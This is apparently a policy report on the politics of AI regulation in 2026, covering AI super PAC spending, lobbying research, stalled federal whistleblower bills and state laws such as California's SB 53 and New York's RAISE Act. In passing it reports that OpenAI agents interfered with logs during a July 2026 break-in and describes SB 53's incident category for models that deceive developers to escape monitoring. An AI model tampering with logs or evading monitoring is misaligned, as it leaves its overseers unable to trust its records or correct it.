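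Two networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First started a few months later to counter it. The figures below come mainly from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), and the details of Public First's donors from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

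| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, $25 million | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit, but not for use in elections |
| New York primary, June | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
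| Largest losses listed for November | South Carolina Senate, $4.8 million (with an allied group) | Florida's 25th District, $857,000 |
| A win in November | Florida's 25th District, $260,000 | Nebraska Senate, $274,000 |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, so the campaign against him was the clearest attempt to punish a legislator. The act was already law when he lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future probably didn't gain a friendlier representative for the district, but it may have made other legislators notice what could happen to them.

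That kind of success is hard to measure, because a legislator who drops an idea out of fear leaves no record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that fear is the main source of such committees' power and that the midterm results have weakened it. She also explains why their advertised success rates mean little. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but 74 of those wins came in races where its candidate was a favorite, and it won only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

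The AI committees also avoided risk. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, the Republican they supported, Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice, so industry money may have lost her votes. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

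Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the election went badly for Republicans generally, and most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost. These races are therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of either network's policies.

Safety and populist groups outspent the industry side in these elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in super PAC spending, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from opponents of strict regulation. Sataua cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The first count undermines Steinhauser's claim, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The claim does not fit lobbying either, because Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing spenders, supports stronger safeguards.

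### How much does money explain?

The most thorough test of this question covers lobbying in general. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which produced a list of 98 issues, many too obscure to reach the news. The researchers identified the sides on each issue, compared the resources of each side and followed the outcomes for about four years.

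About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, partly because wealthy groups often disagree with each other and poorer groups often have a wealthy ally. Predicting that policy would stay the same was much more accurate than predicting the outcome from resources, because a proposal must succeed at every stage and defenders of existing policy need to block it only once.

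In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay estimated that it took about three and a half lobbyists supporting a proposal to offset one opposing it. The exact ratio depends on her sample, but it is consistent with Baumgartner's finding that blocking a proposal is easier than passing one.

The AI disputes fit this research well. Many of the same companies have both opposed federal duties and asked for federal preemption. They have mostly succeeded when they wanted Congress to do nothing and failed when they needed it to act, even with a sympathetic president. If money were the main cause, those results should differ less.

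Lobbying can still do harm. Existing policy partly reflects earlier lobbying, so a company that defends it may be protecting something won that way. The 98-issue study started with issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it would miss proposals that legislators never made. It also predates the 2010 court decisions that allowed super PACs, so it doesn't measure how well threats of unlimited campaign spending work.

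The evidence that money buys access is stronger. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. When the group described the attendees as donors and not just constituents, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. But a company that gets an early meeting can explain a leaked document before its critics do, and the member may not hear from anyone else for weeks.

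Lobbying plausibly contributed to the failure of the Kids Online Safety Act, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the free-speech objections. Most bills fail even without a rich opponent, so failure alone does not prove that a company blocked this one. Notes from the meetings, or a record of a provision being dropped soon after a company asked for its removal, would be stronger evidence, but the filings contain neither.

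The companies' critics also benefit from the status quo. Safety groups, unions and civil liberties groups helped keep state AI laws in force in 2025 and 2026, and they succeeded partly because they were asking Congress not to act. Their advertisements and statements may also have pushed Trahan toward her weaker form of preemption, though the midterms had strengthened her position before she proposed it. From January the safety groups will ask for a new federal law, and their opponents will need only a filibuster or a veto to stop it.

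## Whose job is it to follow up?

Nobody in Congress has a duty to keep track of a disclosure, whereas a company that opposes a bill can pay people to watch it until it passes or fails. More than a dozen committees can examine some part of an AI company's conduct, and each may ignore the rest. The main bill for AI insiders would protect people who report a danger, but it would not require anyone to act on the report.

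### Who has authority over AI

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a guide to the congressional committees that matter for AI. It lists eight in the Senate and seven in the House, but leaves out the two labor committees that received the AI whistleblower bills.

The two chambers also divide AI issues among their committees differently. The Senate Commerce Committee covers both consumer protection and science, which the House splits between two committees. Export controls on advanced chips belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate and to Foreign Affairs in the House.

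Suppose an engineer tells Congress that her company fired her for objecting to the release of an AI model. She adds that intruders could steal the model, that the company misled customers about the model's safety, and that the tests behind those safety claims were unsound.

| Part of the disclosure | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Education and Workforce |
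| The security flaw | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| The misleading claims | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| The unsound tests | Commerce | Science, Space, and Technology |

A disclosure isn't referred to a committee on the parliamentarian's advice, as a bill would be. The engineer goes to whichever office she trusts or can reach, and that office decides whether to tell the others. A chair who takes the case may pursue only the part within the committee's charter. Chairs' subpoena powers also differ. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chair of the Senate's Homeland Security committee can issue a subpoena without the senior Democrat's consent, while Ted Cruz was still seeking that power at Commerce.

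Overlap between committees has one advantage, since an insider whom one chair ignores can try another. Josh Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents in September, although AI was not among its official subjects. But overlap also leads to parallel inquiries. Between 31 July and 29 October 2026, members sent OpenAI at least six letters about the Hugging Face break-in or its aftermath, and no office was responsible for comparing the answers.

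### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the Senate on 15 May 2025. Two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, joined him, as did the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced the same text in the House that day as H.R. 3460. BillTrack50 lists eight House sponsors, six of them Democrats.

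In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Chuck Grassley's office gave restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. Another reason is that existing law covers AI insiders poorly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal protection for private employees mostly depends on reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July break-in and warned a government body might have had no protection, because the danger was not clearly illegal.

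The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees who report a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law or a company's failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the lapse or violation had occurred.

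Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to fix the problem. If the company punished them, they would:

- complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court for a jury trial if it had not decided within 180 days
- get their job back if they won, with double back pay, interest, damages and legal fees
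- keep these rights whatever they had signed, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration

The bill takes its rules of proof from a law on airline employees. An employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These rules would matter in a case like OpenAI's October dismissals, where the two sides give different reasons.

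Reading the text against recent cases shows how much depends on whom an insider tells.

| Insider | What they did | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Told a Senate subcommittee that security flaws exposed OpenAI's models to theft | Yes |
| Two OpenAI employees | Reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring | Probably, if the danger they described was specific |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | Raised safety concerns at OpenAI; two of them worked with outside investigators | Possibly for concerns raised with managers, probably not for contact with outside researchers |
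| Jacob Coxon | Posted a warning about Anthropic and OpenAI on X | No, because the bill does not cover public statements |
| METR's investigators | Examined the break-in from outside OpenAI | Probably not, because they did not work for OpenAI |

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose closing the last two gaps by covering anyone who has access to a company's unreleased systems under a written agreement, and by protecting public disclosure when official reporting has failed or the danger is imminent. They also note that courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares, which are a large part of many AI researchers' pay.

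Their sharpest criticism is of the words "appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law contains such a test, and a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the employee had nothing to report. The reasonable-belief standard reduces this risk, since an employee who honestly and reasonably thought the response inadequate could still win. But it would take years of litigation to learn how well that protection works, and removing the phrase would have little downside.

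The Labor Department's record is another reason for caution. Gitau and colleagues report that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

Neither bill requires the person who receives a report to read it, investigate it or reply. The legislation would make it safer to write to a member of Congress, which is valuable in itself, but the member could still do nothing.

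#### Nineteen months in committee

Grassley could not schedule a vote on his own bill. Because the bill regulates employment, the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. Five of the six original sponsors sit on the Judiciary Committee, but only one of HELP's 23 members, Hawley, has signed on. The House sent its version to the Education and Workforce Committee.

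Later in 2025, a coalition of 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed only the referral in the summer of 2026, and there is no sign of a hearing or markup since. By the twelve-month measure, both bills stalled in May 2026.

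Grassley and Coons tried to bypass HELP by filing almost the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Senate never reached the amendment because a motion to take up the defense bill got 50 votes to 46, according to POGO, ten short of the 60 needed to end debate. The House had passed its own defense bill 216–212 in July, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that text with the Senate committee's version. Negotiators sometimes add provisions that neither chamber has debated, so the whistleblower text could still become law this year, though nothing public suggests that it will. Otherwise, both bills and the amendment lapse on 3 January 2027.

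The U.S. Senate's less famous *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) also protects whistleblowers, and Grassley cosponsored it too. Its sponsor, Gary Peters of Michigan, was the senior Democrat on the committee that received it. The committee reported it nine months after its introduction, and the full Senate later took it up by unanimous consent. The bill deals with federal contractors and amends an existing system, so it probably faced less resistance from industry. Still, a sponsor with a senior seat on the committee handling a bill can keep asking for a markup.

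Nobody on the HELP committee has publicly explained the delay, and the committee may simply have had other priorities. Even the bill's supporters do not always put it first. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as grounds for a strong law (ARI, 2026). The coalition named binding standards, independent evaluations and respect for state laws as the minimum, but listed whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserve attention. Obernolte has put similar protections into the broader draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, so they are tied to the dispute over preemption.

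### After the hearing

After a hearing, members who ran out of time can send the witness written questions. The chair usually keeps the record open for a week or two to collect these questions and requests answers by a set date. If the answers are late or evasive, the committee can ask again, publish the record without them, or begin the slow process of issuing a subpoena.

Letters sent outside a hearing carry even less weight. Meta and OpenAI both missed deadlines set in such letters, apparently without formal consequence, and OpenAI also left some questions unanswered.

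The people who could follow up also change. Policy aides in congressional offices often leave a post within two or three years, while the Kids Online Safety Act has been pending for almost five. When control of a chamber changes, as it will in both chambers in January, most of the outgoing majority's committee staff lose their jobs. House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, so the new committee has to reissue them.

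The files survive, but outsiders can't use them to find out what happened. Committees send their old records to the National Archives, where most House committee records stay closed for 30 years and most Senate ones for 20. If Meta gave Hawley's subcommittee the drafts of its chatbot rules, the public might first see them in the mid-2040s. A committee can recall its own files later, but only if someone on the new staff knows they exist.

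### The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds

The House created the nonpartisan Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds in its rules for the Congress that began in 2019. The office teaches members' staff how to receive a disclosure, keep the source's identity secret, store documents safely and explain which laws protect the source. It also publishes guidance, and Gitau and colleagues drew on its standards when they assessed the AI bill.

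This work addresses the risk that an aide could end a whistleblower's career by forwarding an email with the sender's name on it or calling the company to check a story. But the office does not investigate, represent whistleblowers or take over their cases. It cannot make a member reply, and it keeps no public account of what members' offices did with the disclosures they received. It also serves only the House. Saunders and Frances Haugen both testified in the Senate, which has no such office.

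### Duties to respond

Other institutions do have to answer when someone points out a problem, and researchers or the institutions themselves have measured the results.

| Who must reply, and to whom | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British government departments, to select committees of the House of Commons | Two months, by convention | Departments accepted about 40 percent of recommendations and carried out a similar share |
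| US federal agencies, to GAO and Congress | 180 days, by law | Agencies carried out roughly three-quarters of recommendations within four years |
| US Transportation Department, to the National Transportation Safety Board | 90 days, by law | Recipients of all kinds have accepted more than 80 percent of recommendations since 1967 |

The British figures come from *Selective Influence* (2011), in which Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London tracked the recommendations of seven committees from 1997 to 2010. Departments often reply late, and their replies can be polite but lack substance. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded, which is a fairly good record for committees that cannot compel a government to act.

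GAO keeps a public list of its recommendations and marks each one as open or closed. Before closing one as implemented, its staff ask for evidence that the agency has acted, not just a promise, and they often keep asking for years after the original auditors have moved to other work. Congressional inquiries into technology companies lack this kind of follow-up most. But GAO also uses the share of its recommendations that are implemented to judge its own performance, which gives it some reason to recommend things that agencies are willing to do.

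When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, makes a recommendation to the Transportation Department, the department must say whether it will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal. The board then publicly rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable. It can't enforce its recommendations, and delays can last decades. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board urged railroads to install systems that stop a train automatically. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

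The three percentages are not directly comparable, because the recommendations differ in difficulty and each study measures success differently. They also don't isolate the effect of the deadline, since nobody has run the same system without one. The systems reliably produce a record, so an outsider can find out who refused to do what, and when. All of them deal with recommendations made after an investigation, whereas a disclosure comes earlier, when someone still has to find out whether it is true.

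### New channels in Europe and California

The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers that earlier stage. It requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the source what they have done within three months, or six in justified cases. If they take no appropriate action in that time, the source may go public and keep legal protection. This gives authorities a reason to act before the deadline.

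In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Insiders can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Act's timetable extended the directive's protection to such reports from August 2026. But the directive's deadlines bind national authorities, not the Commission, so a source who writes to the AI Office has a weaker claim to a timely answer.

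California's AI safety law, SB 53, has split follow-up work between developers and state offices since January 2026. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. From January 2027, that office and the attorney general will each send the legislature a yearly summary, with details combined so that nobody can identify the sources.

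The protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. It now protects mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who stumbles on a problem elsewhere in the company may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues add that a safety concern must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the July break-in would have struggled to qualify for protection unless the company was also violating the state law.

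Both channels are too new to judge. California's first summaries will show how many people used its channel, but legislators will not be able to tell from them whether any particular warning led to action.

### What a working duty would need

These systems, and the failures since 2021, suggest what Congress would need if it wanted someone to follow up.

- One named recipient would log each disclosure and send its parts to the right committees. The ombuds office or GAO could do this with new authority, as could an existing committee or a new one.
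- The recipient would have to acknowledge the disclosure and decide on it by fixed dates. The EU's rule is the best model, because a source who hears nothing becomes free to speak publicly.
- Someone would need access to the company's documents. Outside investigators saw only part of OpenAI's records, so the recipient should be able to ask a committee for a subpoena and receive a yes or no in writing.
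- The source would need protection from the first contact, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would largely provide.
- A public report would list what the recipient examined, what it asked for, what the company refused and how the matter ended.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, but House Democrats learned of the warning from a newspaper in October, months after the break-in. If the employees had been able to report it safely to an office with a deadline, someone outside the company might have asked about monitoring before July. But the employees might still have decided not to report it, and an office whose staff could not read a test log would have learned little from them.

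If only four people knew about a flaw, even a vague public description may identify the source, and a report about an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. California's approach of publishing combined totals avoids these risks but hides whether anyone followed up on a given case. A better compromise would be to publish the dates and type of action for each case immediately, and the substance only after the source agrees and the company has repaired the flaw.

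Cost is a serious problem because an open channel attracts many reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A congressional office for AI would get far fewer, but it would still need staff who can sort them quickly, and Congress is already short of such people. Limiting the duty to reports from current and recent employees, contractors and outside evaluators would remove most of the unhelpful ones, but it would occasionally miss a good tip from someone else.

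Some reports will be false, whether through malice or an honest mistake about someone else's project. A duty to examine a claim would not oblige anyone to believe it, and it could help an innocent company, which now has no way to get an official finding in its favor. The recipient should close weak cases early and keep the names of the accused out of its public reports unless the claims are proven. The greater danger is probably that a busy office will meet every deadline with a form letter. Grading the replies, as the transportation board does, would partly remedy this if someone independent did the grading.

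Each chamber writes its own rules, and a majority can change or waive them, so no duty of this kind would bind a House or Senate that wanted to avoid a subject. This also makes a modest version easy to adopt. The House votes on its rules at the start of each Congress by simple majority, with no filibuster and no presidential signature, which is how it created the ombuds office. House committees already have to publish an activity report every two years. In January the new majority could require those reports to list the disclosures each committee received and what it did about them.

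## Where have disclosures led to law, and what was different there?

Britain, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on problems that technology company insiders described, while the main US federal bills on the same problems have not become law. In several of these places, officials had begun work on a law before the insider came forward, so the disclosure may have affected the law's wording or timing more than whether it passed. Frances Haugen's testimony offers the best comparison because she gave much the same account in Washington, London and Brussels within five weeks.

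### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, four months before the first newspaper articles based on Haugen's documents. When she testified in London on 25 October 2021, a temporary committee of both Houses of Parliament, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, was already examining the draft and had to report by December. The bill became law on 26 October 2023.

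The Online Safety Act makes platforms assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and content that harms children. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Haugen cannot have supplied the law's central idea, because the May draft already required companies to consider how their algorithms spread harmful material. Three later changes to the draft fit her evidence more closely.

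The first concerns executives who withhold information. The draft would have delayed by about two years the criminal penalties for managers who failed to answer Ofcom's questions. On 4 November, ten days after Haugen's testimony, the minister in charge, Nadine Dorries, told the committee that she wanted a much shorter delay. The bill she introduced in March 2022 cut it to two months and added offenses such as destroying evidence. Haugen's main accusation was that Facebook had hidden what it knew, so both the subject and the timing are consistent with her testimony having influenced the change. But children's charities had also been asking for tougher penalties on managers.

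Haugen also objected that the draft left out paid advertising. She argued that Facebook's ranking system made angry, divisive advertisements cheaper to run. The committee recommended covering advertisements, but the government added only fraudulent ones. Consumer groups, banks and the financial journalist Martin Lewis had campaigned for that change on behalf of people who had lost money to scams. They deserve more credit for it than Haugen, because it did not cover the divisive advertisements she had objected to.

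In November 2022 ministers said that the largest platforms would have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the risks to children. This requirement comes closest to addressing the problem in the Instagram documents, where a company had studied a risk and kept the results to itself. By then, however, there was a more immediate reason to act, because a coroner had found in September that online content contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed a large amount of self-harm material on Instagram and Pinterest.

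The committee's report quotes Haugen repeatedly, so her evidence reached the people revising the bill. But no minister seems to have named her as the reason for any of the three changes. She probably strengthened demands that others were already making.

The British system made it much easier to turn those demands into law. The government that introduced the bill had a large majority in the House of Commons, and such governments largely control the timetable there. Nearly all government bills pass, compared with under 2 percent of bills in Congress. Parliament also agreed to carry the bill over from one annual session to the next, and it survived two changes of prime minister. Collins, who had led the inquiry, was the minister responsible for the bill for a few months in 2022.

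Critics of Britain's Online Safety Bill raised the same free-speech objection that slowed the Kids Online Safety Act. In November 2022, the government responded by dropping the duties on legal content that might harm adults, while keeping those on content that might harm children. When the children's rules took effect in July 2025, many adults faced age checks for the first time, and more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act.

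### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they posed to society, submit to outside audits and give data to researchers. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament's Internal Market Committee on 8 November 2021, five weeks before the committee voted on its amendments. Negotiators reached a deal in April 2022, and the EU adopted the law that October.

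Haugen's clearest request was that Parliament not exempt news media from platforms' moderation. Publishers wanted the exemption because platforms sometimes removed legitimate journalism. Haugen argued that disinformation campaigns would pose as news outlets to exploit it. Parliament rejected the exemption in January 2022, and opponents of the exemption had used her argument in their campaign. The case for her influence is fairly good because Parliament faced a specific choice soon after she spoke and did what she recommended, although groups that study disinformation had already been making the same argument. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 later gave publishers part of what they had wanted, including notice before a large platform suspends their content.

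Haugen also asked for wider access to platforms' data. The Commission's proposal limited access to researchers at academic institutions, but the final law also includes nonprofit groups that do research. Members of the Parliament had proposed similar changes in the summer of 2021, before anyone outside Facebook had seen her documents, so at most she helped those amendments survive. The Commission has since enforced the provision, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

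Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired the committee, said Haugen's revelations exposed a conflict between the platform's business model and its users' interests. Her statement is evidence that lawmakers found Haugen useful, but Parliament backed the law by large majorities, which suggests it would have passed without Haugen.

### California's veto and second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, four months before AI company employees published their "right to warn" letter. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters.

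Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, publicly criticized the company's position. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Those are real weaknesses, but a bill that also covered small models would have applied to many more developers and probably met more opposition.

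On the day of the veto, Newsom announced he would work with outside experts on an alternative. Three of them led the working group that followed: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

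The report neither endorsed nor opposed a particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models without legal risk, and that the state collect incident reports. It also suggested that whistleblower protection might need to extend beyond illegal conduct, since a dangerous practice can be legal. One of its historical examples was the tobacco industry, whose researchers understood the dangers of smoking long before the public did.

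In January 2025, Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report came out, he added transparency duties that followed its recommendations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and Newsom signed it three weeks later, exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
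|---|---|---|
| Who can report with protection | Employees, plus some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks |
| Anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | Yes | Yes, at large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident to the state | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No |
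| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training, for violations that caused or threatened serious harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

The provisions that would have restricted what a company could build or release were dropped. Those on information mostly survived, but in weaker form. The protection covers fewer people, and companies get five times as long to report most incidents.

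SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI's agents did interfere with logs, and the company had designed the tests to measure hacking ability rather than deception. Lawyers could still dispute whether the incident raised the risk of catastrophe enough to count.

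Insiders probably contributed less to the passage of SB 53 than other changes after the 2024 veto. Their support in 2024 was public, specific and well timed, but the governor still vetoed that year's bill. A year later he had a report from experts he had chosen, a milder bill and the backing of one major developer. SB 53 does forbid contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, which closely matches the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. However, California already banned such contracts for reports of illegal conduct, so the new rule extended an existing principle.

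### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act restores the faster reporting deadline that California gave up but, unlike SB 53, does not create a whistleblower protection of its own.

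Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its main duties also begin at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028, the first in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits were among the parts of SB 1047 that California had dropped. A provision that fails in one state can therefore return in another, whereas a bill that fails in Congress has to go back to the same committees.

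### The New York City hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned AI companies and former employees at a hearing of all 51 members, a format it had not used since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* records 106 speakers in just over ten hours. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. None came, but four of the companies sent policy or safety staff.

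Menin got those four to agree to attend partly by threatening subpoenas. Meta agreed early, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted after her office warned that they could be subpoenaed, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council did subpoena SpaceXAI, which had not answered its requests. SpaceXAI then responded but was not expected to send anyone, Chen (2026) reported that morning in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

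Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified to the New York City Council, as did recently departed employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Coxon said humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. He also criticized companies for building fast and fixing problems later. Kokotajlo rejected the argument that American companies must keep going because Chinese ones will.

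The company representatives answered under oath. Sam Altman of OpenAI had avoided doing so a week earlier by declining his invitation to the Senate hearing. But in the most publicized exchange, Menin asked each representative to put a number on the worst-case risk, and none did. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best."

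It was a reasonable answer to a question that no document could have settled. Menin asked a better question, whether the companies had liability insurance for a catastrophe, because it had a factual answer. None of the representatives could confirm that they had it, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also testified. The city's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked which safeguard the companies would resist most, and a statement from his office implied that lawmakers should aim for that one (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). But a company may object most strongly to a rule because it is badly designed, not only because it would constrain the company.

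The package before the council went further than any of the three state laws. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's written testimony describe proposals that would:

- require outside validation before companies could sell or deploy AI systems in the city, and require a kill switch
- give whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city collects because of their reports
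- let people sue AI developers over some kinds of harm, including harm from tools whose safeguards users had bypassed
- set rules for chatbots, incident reports and deceptive deepfakes
- protect employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith

Three weeks after the hearing, Tomkowitz (2026) set out the Chamber's objections in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. The business group argued that the definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary customer service software, and that companies would have to meet standards nobody had written yet. It opposed private lawsuits and payments to whistleblowers, but supported protecting people who make good-faith reports. It also asked whether the city needed its own rules now that the state had the RAISE Act.

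The complaint about definitions deserves an answer, since it would be hard to justify applying a rule meant for powerful models to a shop's booking assistant. The argument about the RAISE Act is weaker, because that law covers only very large developers and does not pay whistleblowers or require outside validation.

The council appears to have taken no vote on the AI package by early December, but on 12 November it passed a related ban on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge shoppers different prices. Fines run up to $1,000 per transaction. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) notes that state legislators had approved a similar ban in June. The council therefore had a state bill to follow, and any shopper could understand the practice it was banning. Outside validation for AI systems is harder to understand,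 and the council had no state bill on it to follow.

Two months is too short to call the package stalled. Menin sponsors part of it and leads the council, so opposition from leadership, which stopped the Senate's children's safety bill in the House in 2024, should be a much smaller obstacle here. If the bills are still pending in October 2027, it will be hard to blame hostile leadership.

### Internal documents in court

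The Facebook documents have had their largest measurable effect through lawsuits. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had harmed young users and misled the public. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' case to an investigation that followed the Wall Street Journal's 2021 articles. Twenty-nine states sued in federal court in 2023, and nine other attorneys general filed separately. Meta settled a week into the trial in Oakland, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

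Meta also agreed to change its products. Under the proposed terms, it will:

- put a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook
- stop sending them push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- check ages more reliably and filter harmful content about eating disorders and self-harm
- limit social comparison features such as counts of likes

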